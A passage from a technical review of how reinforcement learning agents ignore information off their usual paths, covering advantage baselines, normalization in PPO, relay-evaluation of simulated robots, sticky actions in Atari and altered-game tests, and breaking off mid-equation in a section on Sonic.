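The experiments with replay buffers and random actions changed which experiences an agent trained on. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau instead changed the score that each action receives during training. This score determines how far PPO and similar methods raise or lower the action's probability. It can be the action-value, $Q$, or the advantage, which is $Q$ minus the value of the state. In all three grids, agents trained on action-values did badly off their usual path while agents trained on advantages did well, even though the two scores change the policy in the same way on average.

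### Why the subtraction should make no difference

These methods follow the policy gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's weights $\theta$ raises the expected return $J$ fastest. It is proportional to an average over the states and actions that the agent meets:

$$\nabla_\theta J \propto \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\big]$$

The second factor is the change in the weights that makes action $a$ more likely in state $s$, and $Q$ sets the size of that change. Suppose training subtracts from $Q$ a baseline $b(s)$, a number that is the same for every action in the state. The subtraction then removes from the average, for each state:

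$$b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s) = 0$$

The result is zero because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. The value of the state is a common baseline, and subtracting it from $Q$ gives the advantage.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a finite batch of samples, and the baseline can then matter a great deal. Researchers have mostly used baselines to make these estimates less noisy. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) compared two baselines that gave equally noisy estimates, on a problem with three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0. All 15 runs with the higher baseline settled on the best action, but some runs with the lower one settled on the action worth 0.7.

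A low baseline has this effect because it makes most scores positive. Whatever the agent tries becomes more likely, so it tries it again and the probability rises further. In a simpler problem, with one action worth 1 and the other worth nothing, Chung and colleagues set the baseline at −1, so that even the worthless action scored +1. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worthless action, depending on the size of the updates. Mei, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved a related result for one type of policy-gradient method. The value baseline helps there mainly by making updates less aggressive, since the noise can grow without limit with or without the baseline.

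Training on raw action-values is the same as using a baseline of zero. Suau argues that this is especially harmful when a network merges several states. If the network distinguishes states only by location, the exact gradient still includes contributions from every state at a given location. But in a small batch, all the samples from that location may come from a single state, and a large update based on them also changes what the agent does in the other states.

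### How the advantage weights common and rare cases

Suau's main theorem describes what the advantage does in this situation. Let $P$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, given what its representation $\Phi$ keeps. If $\Phi$ keeps only the location, $P$ is the share of visits to that location in which this particular state and action occur together. The value of the location is the average of $Q$ over all such pairs, so it splits into the pair in question and the rest:

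$$V^\pi(\Phi(s)) = P\,Q^\pi(s,a) + (1-P)\,\tilde{Q}$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the weighted average of $Q$ over the other pairs. Subtracting this value from $Q^\pi(s,a)$ gives the theorem:

$$A^\pi_\Phi(s,a) = (1-P)\,\big(Q^\pi(s,a) - \tilde{Q}\big)$$

The first factor gets smaller as a pair occurs more often. The formula holds for any weighted average, so the theorem does not depend on the details of the task.

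The theorem requires $Q$ to reflect the full state, while the value, the other term of the advantage, reflects only what the representation keeps. Suau considers this reasonable when the agent estimates $Q$ at least partly from the rewards it receives. An agent that walks to the door without the key receives no reward, even if its network ignores the key. If a network that ignored the key also supplied $Q$, the theorem would not hold in its present form. Suau's analysis also assumes discrete states and actions, though he thinks it could extend to continuous ones.

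### Near the door, with and without the key

Suau illustrates the theorem with a new version of Key2Door, in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Moving right from location 6 takes it to the door, which is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it. He calculated the scores for an agent whose representation keeps only its location, under five policies that pick the best action with different probabilities:

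| Probability of the best action | Visits to location 6 without the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.8% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.6 | 6.9% | 0.118 | −0.882 |
| 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.8 | 0.3% | 0.015 | −0.985 |
| 0.9 | under 0.1% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

In the first row, the agent has the key on 83.2% of its visits. With the key, moving left is worth 0.662, because the agent may still come back and open the door. Without the key, moving left is worth only 0.038, because an agent that moves at random rarely fetches the key and returns. The value of the location is therefore:

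$$0.832\,(0.5\times 0.662 + 0.5\times 1) + 0.168\,(0.5\times 0.038 + 0.5\times 0) \approx 0.695$$

Moving right with the key has an advantage of 1 − 0.695 = 0.305, and moving right without it has an advantage of −0.695. The theorem gives the same advantage for moving right with the key. At location 6, the probability that the agent has the key and moves right is 0.832 × 0.5 = 0.416, and the other combinations of key and action have an average value of 0.477, so the advantage is (1 − 0.416) × (1 − 0.477) = 0.305.

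Under all five policies, moving right has a raw action-value of 1 with the key and 0 without it. A sample with a score of 0 doesn't change the policy, so an agent that trains on action-values learns nothing directly from walking up to the door without the key. Training on advantages strongly discourages this mistake. In the first row, moving right without the key makes up 8.4% of the agent's moves at location 6. Multiplying each move's frequency by the size of its advantage gives 0.058 for moving right without the key and 0.127 for moving right with it, so the rare case has almost half as much weight as the common one.

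By the last row, the mistake is too rare for its large score to help much. Even if the agent lacked the key on one visit in 1,000, the mistake would have only about a fiftieth of the routine move's weight. The drop in the routine move's advantage, from 0.305 to 0.006, matters more. The factor $1-P$ falls roughly sixfold, which explains only part of this drop. The rest comes from the other factor in the theorem, because a good policy can recover from a step to the left with the key, which makes that step worth 0.95. An agent that trains on action-values still gives the routine move a score of 1 every time, and each of those updates may also make the agent more likely to move right without the key.

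The large scores in the rare case also have a drawback. In the first row, turning back without the key is the correct choice, but its advantage is −0.657 because it is worth much less than the average visit to location 6. A single sample of it therefore makes turning back less likely. The update favours turning back only when averaged over both actions, because moving right scores slightly lower still. The smaller routine updates are probably the more dependable benefit.

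### Training on action-values and on advantages

Suau trained agents on each score with PPO and with REINFORCE, an older and simpler policy-gradient method. He ran every combination with ten random seeds in the three grids, and again tested the agents in the originals and the variants. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both, but those trained on action-values did poorly in the variants. The results were similar with REINFORCE, which doesn't limit the size of an update as PPO does, so that limit can't explain the difference.

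Suau then measured how much the policies depended on the information they needed. In Key2Door, he compared the action probabilities with and without the key at all six locations after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 steps. Agents trained on advantages relied on the key more than agents trained on action-values. In the T-Maze, he measured at the same three points and averaged the results over 100 test runs. At the last of these, only the advantage agents still used the signal throughout the maze. In Diversion, where training was shorter, the action-value agents ignored the row by 10,000 steps, while the advantage agents still used it at 20,000.

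These measurements show that the training score affects what an agent ignores, but not exactly how. The advantage agents in the T-Maze never settled on one path for each colour, so they still needed the signal. Training with advantages may therefore have kept them using the signal indirectly, by keeping their routes varied. This would fit Chung and colleagues' finding that a higher baseline keeps a policy varied for longer. The explanation is less natural for Diversion, where the best policy never enters the bottom row.

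*Learning Endogenous Representation in Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Estimation* gives another reason to expect the two scores to produce different representations. The advantage can be written using only variables that are causally related to the agent's actions, which is generally impossible for action-values. For example, if an office robot got a bonus on sunny days whatever it did, the weather would change all its action-values but none of its advantages. Advantages can therefore help a network ignore irrelevant variables. The key in Key2Door is different because the agent's actions determine whether it has the key, and the danger is that the network will stop using it.

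Suau does not claim that advantages guarantee a representation based on the right causes. He also draws no conclusions about larger tasks.

### Whether normalization caused the earlier failures

PPO normally trains on advantages, so these results seem to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which PPO agents developed habits. Suau suggests that the cause was advantage normalization. Most versions of PPO subtract the batch's average from each advantage, then divide by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the advantages are. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this keeps updates from becoming too large or too small but, unlike subtracting a baseline, changes the gradient. Both of Suau's papers used Stable-Baselines3, which normalizes advantages by default, separately for each small batch (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*).

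Normalization keeps advantages large even near the end of training. Suppose a batch contains 32 moves from location 6, all with the key, under the policy that picks the best action 90% of the time. The agent moves right 29 times, with an advantage of 0.006, and left three times, with an advantage of −0.044. After normalization, each move to the right scores about 0.32 and each move to the left about −3.1. The routine move to the right now scores roughly what it did when the agent was choosing at random. Real batches mix moves from the whole corridor, but normalization has the same effect whenever all the advantages in a batch are small. *Muesli* (2021), which presents a reinforcement learning method tested on Atari games, also notes that normalized advantages do not become small even when the policy is close to optimal. The method relies on a falling learning rate to make its updates smaller.

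Suau's description of normalization as removing the scaling effect of the advantage is true between early and late batches, but not within a batch. If one of the 32 moves had been to the right without the key, its normalized score would be about −5.5 and the routine moves would score about 0.2, so the mistake would still stand out. But late in training, most batches contain no such mistake, and normalization makes their routine updates large again.

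When Suau turned normalization on, PPO agents trained on advantages no longer did well in the Key2Door variant. This supports his hypothesis about the earlier failures, but the two experiments differ in other ways. The 2024 version of Key2Door required the agent to remember whether it had collected the key, and the new experiments used a learning rate four times as high. Normalization was presumably on in 2024, since Suau and colleagues do not list it among the settings they changed, but they did not report results without it.

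The test also doesn't show why normalization does harm. Suau plots the normalized agents' returns only in the variants and doesn't measure how much those agents rely on the key. Their poor results could be partly due to less stable learning. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), normalization improved PPO on some simulated robot tasks and made it worse on others. *How to Train PointGoal Navigation Agents on a (Sample and Compute) Budget* (2020) found normalization harmful for agents that learn to navigate indoor scenes. In its tests, neither division by a very small standard deviation early in training nor unreliable batch statistics later fully explained the instability.

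There is independent evidence that normalization inflates late updates. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) trained a language model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. With normalization, the advantages grew during training even though the model had little left to learn. Without it, the model earned a similar reward in training and did better on separate competition problems. Those problems test generalization to new questions rather than habits, so the study supports Suau's account of the updates but not his account of how they affect an agent's representation.

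The evidence makes normalization a likely cause of the 2024 PPO results. A designer who wants to avoid habits therefore needs to check both whether a program uses advantages and how it processes them.

### Larger batches

If the trouble with action-values is that small batches miss rare cases, larger batches should help. Suau tested this with PPO agents trained on action-values. Larger batches seemed to improve their results in the Key2Door and Diversion variants, but made little difference in the T-Maze. Suau does not explain the exception, though it may be because the T-Maze is the only one of the three tasks that requires memory in this version.

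Larger batches are a limited remedy. If the agent lacks the key on one visit in 1,000 to location 6, a batch needs about 700 visits to that location to have an even chance of including such a case. The standard batch in these experiments had 32 steps from the whole corridor. If the policy stops producing the rare case, even a very large batch collected with that policy will not contain it. Larger batches also mean fewer updates from the same amount of experience, so an improvement could come partly from the policy changing more slowly.

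### Whether an agent has to converge first

The Key2Door figures qualify Suau and colleagues' view that the danger arises mainly after convergence. An agent that chooses at random already has the key on 83.2% of its visits to location 6. Runs start at the key's end of the corridor, so the layout creates much of the correlation between being at location 6 and having the key before the agent has learned anything. An agent that picks the best action only 70% of the time has the key on 98.2% of its visits.

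Whether the agent has a habit depends on how much it would gain by checking for the key, as well as on how strong the correlation is. At location 6, checking helps only when the key is missing, and the gain is then the value of turning back. For the random policy, the average gain per visit is 0.168 × 0.038, or about 0.006. It rises to 0.019 when the agent picks the best action 60% of the time, then falls to 0.009 at 70% and 0.002 at 80%. The gain is small early on because the agent, which often arrives without the key, is unlikely to fetch it and return. It falls later because the agent almost never arrives without the key, although it could then easily fetch it.

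On these figures, the reward for checking peaks partway through training and nearly disappears well before the policy becomes fixed. The calculation covers only one location under five fixed policies, but the returns of the 2024 PPO agents in the variants rose and fell in a similar way. A misleading correlation can therefore become strong, and the incentive to check weak, before the policy fully converges. Suau's measurements, taken at three points in each task, are too widely spaced to show whether agents form the habit at that stage.

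## Trained agents placed off their usual paths in an unchanged environment

Suau and colleagues built their grids around shortcuts they already knew. In a video game or a simulated robot, nobody knows in advance which shortcuts a network might find, so researchers have used a less targeted test, in which they start a trained agent off its usual path without changing its task. Concern that agents might fail such a test goes back to agents that played Atari games from memory.

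### Memorized games and sticky actions

Researchers usually run Atari games through the Arcade Learning Environment, a program that imitates the old console. The console had no source of randomness, and the program originally started each game in the same state, so a given sequence of joystick moves always led to the same result. An agent could score well by repeating a good sequence without using the screen image.

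*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) showed that a deliberately crude algorithm called the Brute could outscore DQN in some games by repeating its best past play. The Brute stores every history of actions and screens it has been through in a tree and follows the best one so far, occasionally trying a random action in search of a better one. After 50 million frames of play, it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, against 3,501 for DQN, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, against 673. It did worse than DQN in the other three games tested, and hardly scored at all in Freeway. In an earlier comparison with different rules, it had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

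Machado and colleagues introduced "sticky actions" to discourage memorization. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the last action instead of carrying out the one the agent has just chosen. A switch from moving left to moving right, for example, comes at least one frame late a quarter of the time and at least two frames late one time in 16. A frame lasts about a sixtieth of a second, so the delay only slightly hinders an agent that reacts to the screen. But a memorized sequence with 20 changes of action would run exactly as planned only about 0.3% of the time.

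With sticky actions, the Brute's average fell to 308 in Asterix and 148 in Space Invaders, while DQN's barely changed, at 3,123 and 687. These agents had sticky actions throughout training, so the results show which methods can learn with them. They do not show whether a DQN agent trained without sticky actions would cope with them afterwards.

Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, disturbed two sets of game-playing networks in 61 games. An evolutionary algorithm had produced the first set in fully deterministic games and the second in games with a random action on 0.5% of frames. Repeating actions at random badly damaged the first set's scores but had very little effect on the second's. Even 0.5% random actions were enough to disrupt the first set, which relied on memorization. The second set scored lower than the first when neither was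 disturbed.

Machado and colleagues also considered starting each game after a random pause, or from a position taken from a human's play. Both stop an agent from relying on a single sequence of actions, but the game is deterministic after the start, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones prevents memorization but can be too harsh in games such as Q\*bert, where one wrong move can be as damaging as in the cliff-walking example. Sticky actions became part of the program, and in its documentation, *Environment Specifications*, the Farama Foundation strongly encourages researchers to keep the default level of randomness.

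Suau and colleagues count memorized action sequences as a form of policy confounding, because an agent that follows a fixed policy in a deterministic game can tell its situation from its previous actions alone. The Brute's tree records screens as well as actions, so the Brute ignores neither. It fails instead because sticky actions keep producing histories it has never seen or has seen too rarely to learn from. An agent can therefore do badly off its usual path without having a habit.

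### Taking over from another agent

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proposed several ways to put an agent in states that are reachable but off its own path. The experimenter can make the agent take a few random actions, start it from a point in a human's game, or let it take over midway through another agent's run. The last method, called an agent swap, needs no human players and produces states from which at least one agent can do well.

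Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, tested a similar idea on a large scale and called it relay-evaluation. They used four simulated robots that learn to run: a humanoid, a two-legged walker, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". For each robot, they trained ten agents with each of four algorithms, 160 agents in all. The algorithms were PPO, the off-policy methods SAC and TD3, and a variant of PPO designed to tolerate small errors in the agent's observations. The variant used for the humanoid was different from the one used for the other three robots.

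Each agent first did 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps. Lan and colleagues kept the 100 runs with the highest returns and picked five states from each, early enough to leave at least 500 steps. The other agents for that robot then took over from these states. An agent failed if the simulator ended the run within 500 steps, usually because the robot had fallen over. The agents that had produced the states also continued from them, to check that the states were manageable.

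The table shows the percentage of times agents failed when they took over from others trained with the same algorithm. The figures in brackets are for the agents that had produced the states.

| Robot | SAC | TD3 | PPO | Hardened PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0 (0.9) | 60.5 (0.6) | 81.6 (3.9) | 77.0 (0.1) |
| Walker2d | 26.9 (0.8) | 36.9 (0.3) | 70.1 (0.0) | 76.2 (0.6) |
| Hopper | 32.6 (0.4) | 19.8 (0.5) | 56.5 (0.9) | 39.5 (0.0) |
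| Ant | 2.7 (0.6) | 10.0 (1.1) | 3.5 (1.0) | 3.8 (1.3) |

On the Humanoid, PPO agents failed from 81.6% of other PPO agents' states, while the agents that had produced those states failed from 3.9% of them. For SAC, the figures were 38.0% and 0.92%. The SAC agents failed in 0.62% of runs from the usual starting position, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Taking over from an agent trained with a different algorithm could be harder still. On the Humanoid, TD3 agents failed from 96.2% of the states that hardened PPO agents produced. The hardened agents also did poorly on most robots, so learning to tolerate small errors in observations evidently does not teach an agent to recover from an unfamiliar position. The Ant was the exception, with failure rates mostly below 10% whichever algorithms Lan and colleagues paired. They attributed this to its four legs, which make it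 hard to knock over.

Lan and colleagues report an average failure rate of 38.0% plus or minus 33.9 for SAC on the Humanoid, so some agents must have coped far better than others. The rate also depends on which agents produce the starting states. When they trained 40 new SAC agents with randomly chosen settings and used the best ten to produce the states, the original SAC agents failed from only 16.6% of those states. Some of the new agents may have run more slowly, which would make it easier to take over from them. The failure rates therefore apply to particular sets of agents and don't measure the share of all reachable states from which an agent would fail.

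Lan and colleagues ruled out the objection that the simulator ends runs too readily. They let runs continue after the robot had officially failed, and counted a run as a failure only if its return over 500 steps was below 500, compared with a normal return of about 2,800. On the Humanoid, SAC agents still failed from 31% of the states taken from other SAC agents.

### Why the robots fall

Lan and colleagues watched the humanoids run and saw that each agent kept its balance by holding its upper body in a particular posture, which differed between agents. An agent that takes over from another has to move the body into its own posture without falling. Most failures came soon after the takeover. On the Humanoid, SAC agents failed from about 31% of other SAC agents' states within 100 steps, and from 21% within 50.

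Lan and colleagues also drew a two-dimensional map of the states visited by six humanoid agents, two trained with each of three algorithms. The six sets of states hardly overlapped, even between agents trained with the same algorithm. The mapping method, t-SNE, places similar states near each other but does not preserve distances reliably, so the map is more reliable as evidence that the agents ran differently than as a measure of how much.

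The agents' own value estimates predicted failure to some extent. When a SAC agent took over from another SAC agent on the Humanoid, its estimate averaged 103 in states from which it went on to fail, 305 in states from which it succeeded, and 590 in its own usual states. On the Hopper, the corresponding averages were 337, 355 and 363, which are too close together to be much use for predicting failure.

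The estimates were also too low in states the agents could handle. After a successful takeover on the Humanoid, SAC agents earned an average of 2,733 over the next 500 steps, almost the same as the 2,743 that the original agents earned from those states. Yet the estimates of the agents that had taken over were only about half as high there as in their own usual states.

### Restarting from the agent's own old states

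If agents fail because they train only on their own way of running, they might do better if they sometimes started from other positions. Lan and colleagues first tested this by training SAC agents that began about 90% of their episodes from states that separately trained SAC agents had visited. With 16 of these helper agents, the failure rate on the Humanoid from other SAC agents' states fell from 38.0% to 13.2%. With only one helper, it rose to 55.7%, perhaps because the new agent adapted too closely to that helper's way of running.

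Training 16 extra agents takes a lot of computation, so the researchers developed Self-Trajectory Augmentation, which uses only the agent's own past. During training, the program saves states from which the agent earned a good reward over the next 50 steps. Most new runs then start from a saved state and last 100 steps, and the rest start normally. To choose a saved state, the program draws five at random and uses the one to which the agent now assigns the lowest value. This tends to select states that the agent once handled well but is no longer confident about.

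SAC agents trained in this way failed much less often when they took over from other SAC agents:

| Robot | Ordinary SAC | With 16 helpers | With Self-Trajectory Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 38.0% | 13.2% | 5.8% |
| Walker2d | 26.9% | 5.4% | 7.3% |
| Hopper | 32.6% | 2.6% | 9.8% |

In normal runs, they performed as well as ordinary SAC agents trained for the same three million steps. On the hardest states, which came from hardened PPO agents on the Humanoid, the failure rate fell from 83.8% to 25.2%. Lan and colleagues chose a setting separately for each robot, which may make these results look slightly better than they otherwise would. With the Humanoid's setting, the failure rates from other SAC agents' states were 9.6% on the Walker2d and 14.1% on the Hopper, still well below those of ordinary SAC.

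Much of the benefit comes from the choice of starting state. When the program picked saved states at random instead of looking for low values, agents started from other SAC agents' states failed 19.7% of the time on the Humanoid and 20.1% on the Walker2d.

Enlarging the replay buffer was not enough for SAC agents. When Lan and colleagues extended it from one million steps to the whole of training, the failure rate fell only from 38.0% to 34.1% on the Humanoid and rose from 26.9% to 41.3% on the Walker2d. A larger buffer had protected DQN agents in the grid worlds. One possible reason for the difference is that random moves in a small grid soon cover most of the situations that matter, while a robot that moves at random mostly falls over. A buffer can only preserve what the agent has experienced, whereas restarting from an old position lets the improved agent find out what it can now achieve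 from there.

Each new agent still ran in a single posture of its own, but could now return to it after taking over from another agent. The states the new agents had saved during training were more varied than any one agent's usual states, but did not cover all of the positions in which the other agents left them. They must therefore have learned something that carried over to positions they had not practised.

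### Exploring at the start of each run

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) studied a related remedy. They call a state reachable if some policy could encounter it during training. Their agents train on a fixed set of layouts and are then tested on new ones whose states are all unreachable. This is a harder test than relay-evaluation, which uses only states from the training environment. *Explore-Go* (2024), an earlier paper on the method, points out that an agent can learn to act correctly in every reachable state and still do arbitrarily badly in unreachable ones.

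The paper's simplest example shows how a policy can preserve a misleading cue. An agent starts at the end of one arm of a cross and has to reach the centre. Each of the four training layouts has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that always goes straight to the centre moves in only one direction on each colour, so it can choose its moves from the colour alone. If it wandered to the other arms first, it would need different moves on the same background. The environment pairs each colour with a starting arm, but the colour remains a reliable guide only because the agent goes straight to the centre.

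PPO agents learned all four layouts perfectly and then failed on a white background. Agents that also trained on the other reachable states did much better. This fits the idea that the first group relied on colour. A more direct test for a habit would put the agent on a different arm with a familiar background colour, where a rule based on colour gives the wrong move.

Weltevrede and colleagues found a drawback to visiting more states when they trained DQN agents on 200 layouts of a grid of four connected rooms and tested them on 200 others. Adding some random moves to the replay buffer slightly improved their results on new layouts, but made their value estimates less accurate on average across the training layouts. If an agent strays into an unusual state and never learns how well its own policy would do from there, its value estimate for that state is very unreliable, and Q-learning spreads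 the error to the states that lead there.

Explore-Go begins each training run with a random number of steps of pure exploration, during which the agent ignores the reward. The agent then starts its task from wherever it has ended up and learns only from what happens next. Because it follows its own policy from that point, it gets reliable information about the unusual state's value. The method also suits PPO, since the training data still come from the current policy and only the starting points have changed.

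In the four rooms, Explore-Go improved both DQN and PPO on new layouts, even though its exploration steps counted towards the training budget. PPO did somewhat worse on the training layouts, however. DQN agents that instead explored more throughout training covered more of the possible states and actions than those with Explore-Go, but their value estimates were less accurate and they did worse on new layouts. Explore-Go also helped in a first-person maze game and in simulated control tasks. Most of these tasks involve reaching a particular place or position, so it is less clear how well the method would work on other kinds of task.

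Weltevrede and colleagues consider it trivial that training on more reachable states improves performance in reachable states, so they did not focus their tests on it. The PPO agents in the grid worlds could cope off their usual path early in training but later lost this ability, so training on the extra states probably has to continue. Explore-Go and Self-Trajectory Augmentation both do this by varying the starting points until training ends.

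### A misleading correlation or too little data

Suau and colleagues treat the robots' postures as another form of policy confounding. Suppose, for instance, that a humanoid always leans forward when its left foot is on the ground. Its network could use the lean to determine which foot is down, and might stop using the reading from the foot. If the network then took over from an agent that leaned differently, it would act as if the wrong foot were down.

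Relay-evaluation does not show that this happened. The agent faces a combination of readings that it has rarely or never met, where a network can be inaccurate even if it uses every reading. Lan and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorized actions for a limited set of states instead of learning to balance, which could be true in either case.

The SAC agents' value estimates point somewhat towards inaccuracy rather than ignored information. A Key2Door agent that ignores the key should value the cell next to the door equally with or without it. The SAC agents, however, gave other agents' states much lower values than their own, even when they could keep running from those states. This evidence is limited because SAC uses separate networks for values and actions, and the action network may ignore an input that the value network uses.

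Witty and colleagues proposed measuring this sort of error by subtracting the return an agent earns from the return it predicted. A large overestimate just before a fall would suggest that the agent had mistaken an unfamiliar state for a familiar one. This would not be proof, since a network trained on too little data can also overestimate its return.

Starting the agent from varied positions gives it more data and breaks up correlations that its usual behaviour creates. This should help under either explanation, so the success of such remedies also does not show which one is correct.

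A better test would change one reading at a time, as Suau and colleagues did with the signal in the T-Maze. In the simulator, an experimenter could change which foot the humanoid has on the ground while keeping its lean the same, then try different actions from each position to see whether the best action had changed. If the best action changed but the agent's action did not, the agent would be ignoring the foot. If the agent's action changed but was still wrong, it would more likely be using the reading inaccurately.

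To show that the agent's own policy was responsible, the experimenter would also have to compare the agent's normal runs with runs in which someone sets the lean from outside. The lean should predict which foot is down, and therefore what will happen next, only in the normal runs. Suau and colleagues use this comparison to define policy confounding. Repeating the test on copies of the network saved earlier in training would show whether the agent had once used the foot reading and later stopped.

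Another experiment could give two groups of agents the same number of extra starting positions, about equally far from their usual path. The lean would still match the foot in the first group's positions but not in the second's. If the agents had merely lacked data, both groups should improve. If they had relied on a misleading correlation, extra practice would give the first group no reason to stop relying on the lean.

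## Games altered after training

Video games let an experimenter change one object at a time. An Atari game keeps the position and colour of its objects in the console's memory, so a program can stop a car or recolour a boxer while the game runs by overwriting the right memory cell. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) presented 50 such changes to 16 games. By 2025 the collection had more than 224 changes to 33 games, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used some of them to test trained agents.

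Unlike relay-evaluation, these tests alter the game itself, so an agent may face situations that could never have come up in training. Earlier tests of this kind mostly made games harder, so the difficulty alone could explain a drop in an agent's score. Blüml and colleagues therefore mainly chose changes that should make a game easier, or at least no harder, and had people play the altered games as a check. They argue that if people do as well as before and an agent does much worse, the agent must have relied on a shortcut.

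### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, the agent and a computer opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's. An earlier study by Delfosse and others, which both HackAtari papers summarize, found that agents used the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball was. When the experimenters hid the opponent or changed how it moved, the agents could no longer catch the ball.

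In the altered game, the opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again only once the agent has hit it back. The change should, if anything, help the agent, because the opponent has less time to get into position. But DQN agents went from winning by 19 points on average to losing by 15, and PPO agents from winning by 18 to losing by 15. An agent that moves at random loses by about 21.

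Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an agent's choice, had not revealed the problem. In Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles. They show that the opponent's paddle affects the agent's choice but not how the agent uses it, so the agent could appear to be watching the paddle in order to aim away from it, as a good player might.

The lower score alone doesn't settle that question either, because the agent isn't used to seeing a moving ball with a motionless opponent. A more direct test would be to move only the opponent's paddle and check whether the agent's paddle follows it.

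The shortcut was also avoidable. Blüml and colleagues tested PPO agents that saw each object as a plain shape on an empty background. These agents could have used the opponent's paddle as a cue just as well as the others, but their average result fell only from 19 to 12. However, they had trained on 40 million frames instead of 200 million, which may partly explain the smaller drop.

### Scores in 17 games

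Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from the screen image. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, with sticky actions at the usual 25%. Blüml and colleagues then tested them, without further training, in 17 games with one to four changes each. The appendix lists 32 changes, and a figure caption gives the same total, but the paper's text gives 30.

The comparison with people used one change in each of 15 games, with players recruited online. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The analysis includes 128 of the 160 people who finished, or 134 according to one passage.

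The table shows average scores before and after six of the changes. M-DQN is a variant of DQN. IMPALA collects experience with many copies of the agent at once and corrects for the data being slightly out of date.

| Game and change | PPO | M-DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
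| Freeway, stopped cars | 31 → 8 | 34 → 0.4 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Boxing, red player | 99 → −1 | 95 → −2 | 94 → −3 | −2.8 → −0.9 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 391 → 4 | 284 → 15 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 13,588 → 81 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,961 → 1,412 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of a random agent, $R$, from the player's score, $M$, and calculate the relative change:

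$$\frac{(M_{\text{altered}}-R_{\text{altered}})-(M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}})}{|M_{\text{original}}-R_{\text{original}}|}$$

In Pong, this gives a drop of about 85% for PPO and 10% for IMPALA. IMPALA was the least affected of the six algorithms, but still lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games. People improved in 13 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man.

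Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting and correcting its data may have helped, but they did not test this. IMPALA's neural network may also have helped. They write in the main text that only IMPALA used a more complex network, but in the appendix they describe the PPO agents' network as IMPALA-style too.

Changes of colour had little effect on agents that receive a list of objects instead of an image. SCoBots, object-based agents that use readable decision trees, lost only about 20% of their score overall. Most changes to how a game works still lowered the scores of object-based agents considerably.

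Freeway shows how much the details of a change can matter. The player guides a chicken across ten lanes of traffic and scores a point for each crossing. With all the cars stopped, people's scores doubled, while the PPO agents' average fell from 31 to 8. The agents may have learned to wait for nearby cars to pass, and stopped cars don't. In another version, whose name suggests that the cars stop at the edge of the screen, the same PPO agents averaged 39, up from 31, while IMPALA's score fell from 33 to 11. So the PPO agents could cross when the cars weren't moving, but only with some arrangements of the cars.

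Not every drop in the table indicates a habit. An agent that fails when its boxer turns red is facing an image unlike any in its training, as the coffee robot would be if somebody repainted its office. In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475. These results show that the agents are fragile, but they don't identify any information that the agents ignore.

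### Timers and backgrounds in Sonic

Researchers had already noticed agents relying on odd parts of the screen. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The agents earned reward for advancing the character to the right. Importance maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, and clouds and textures in the background.

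These maps were more useful than the ones for Pong because a good player has little reason to look at a clock to jump over an obstacle. Song and colleagues also trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the ordinary agents. Training agents with the scoreboard blacked out, which removed the timer, helped somewhat on the new levels. The average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while the standard deviation between runs was about 40.

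Song and colleagues used a simplified control problem to study why agents rely on such features. The agent's observation contains two encodings of the same state $s$. The first is the same in every level, and the second differs from level to level. Let $P$ be the best rule for turning the state into an action, and suppose the agent takes a share $\alpha$ of its action from the first encoding and the rest from the second. In a single training level, its action is:

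$$a=\alpha\,Ps+(1-\alpha)\,Ps=Ps$$

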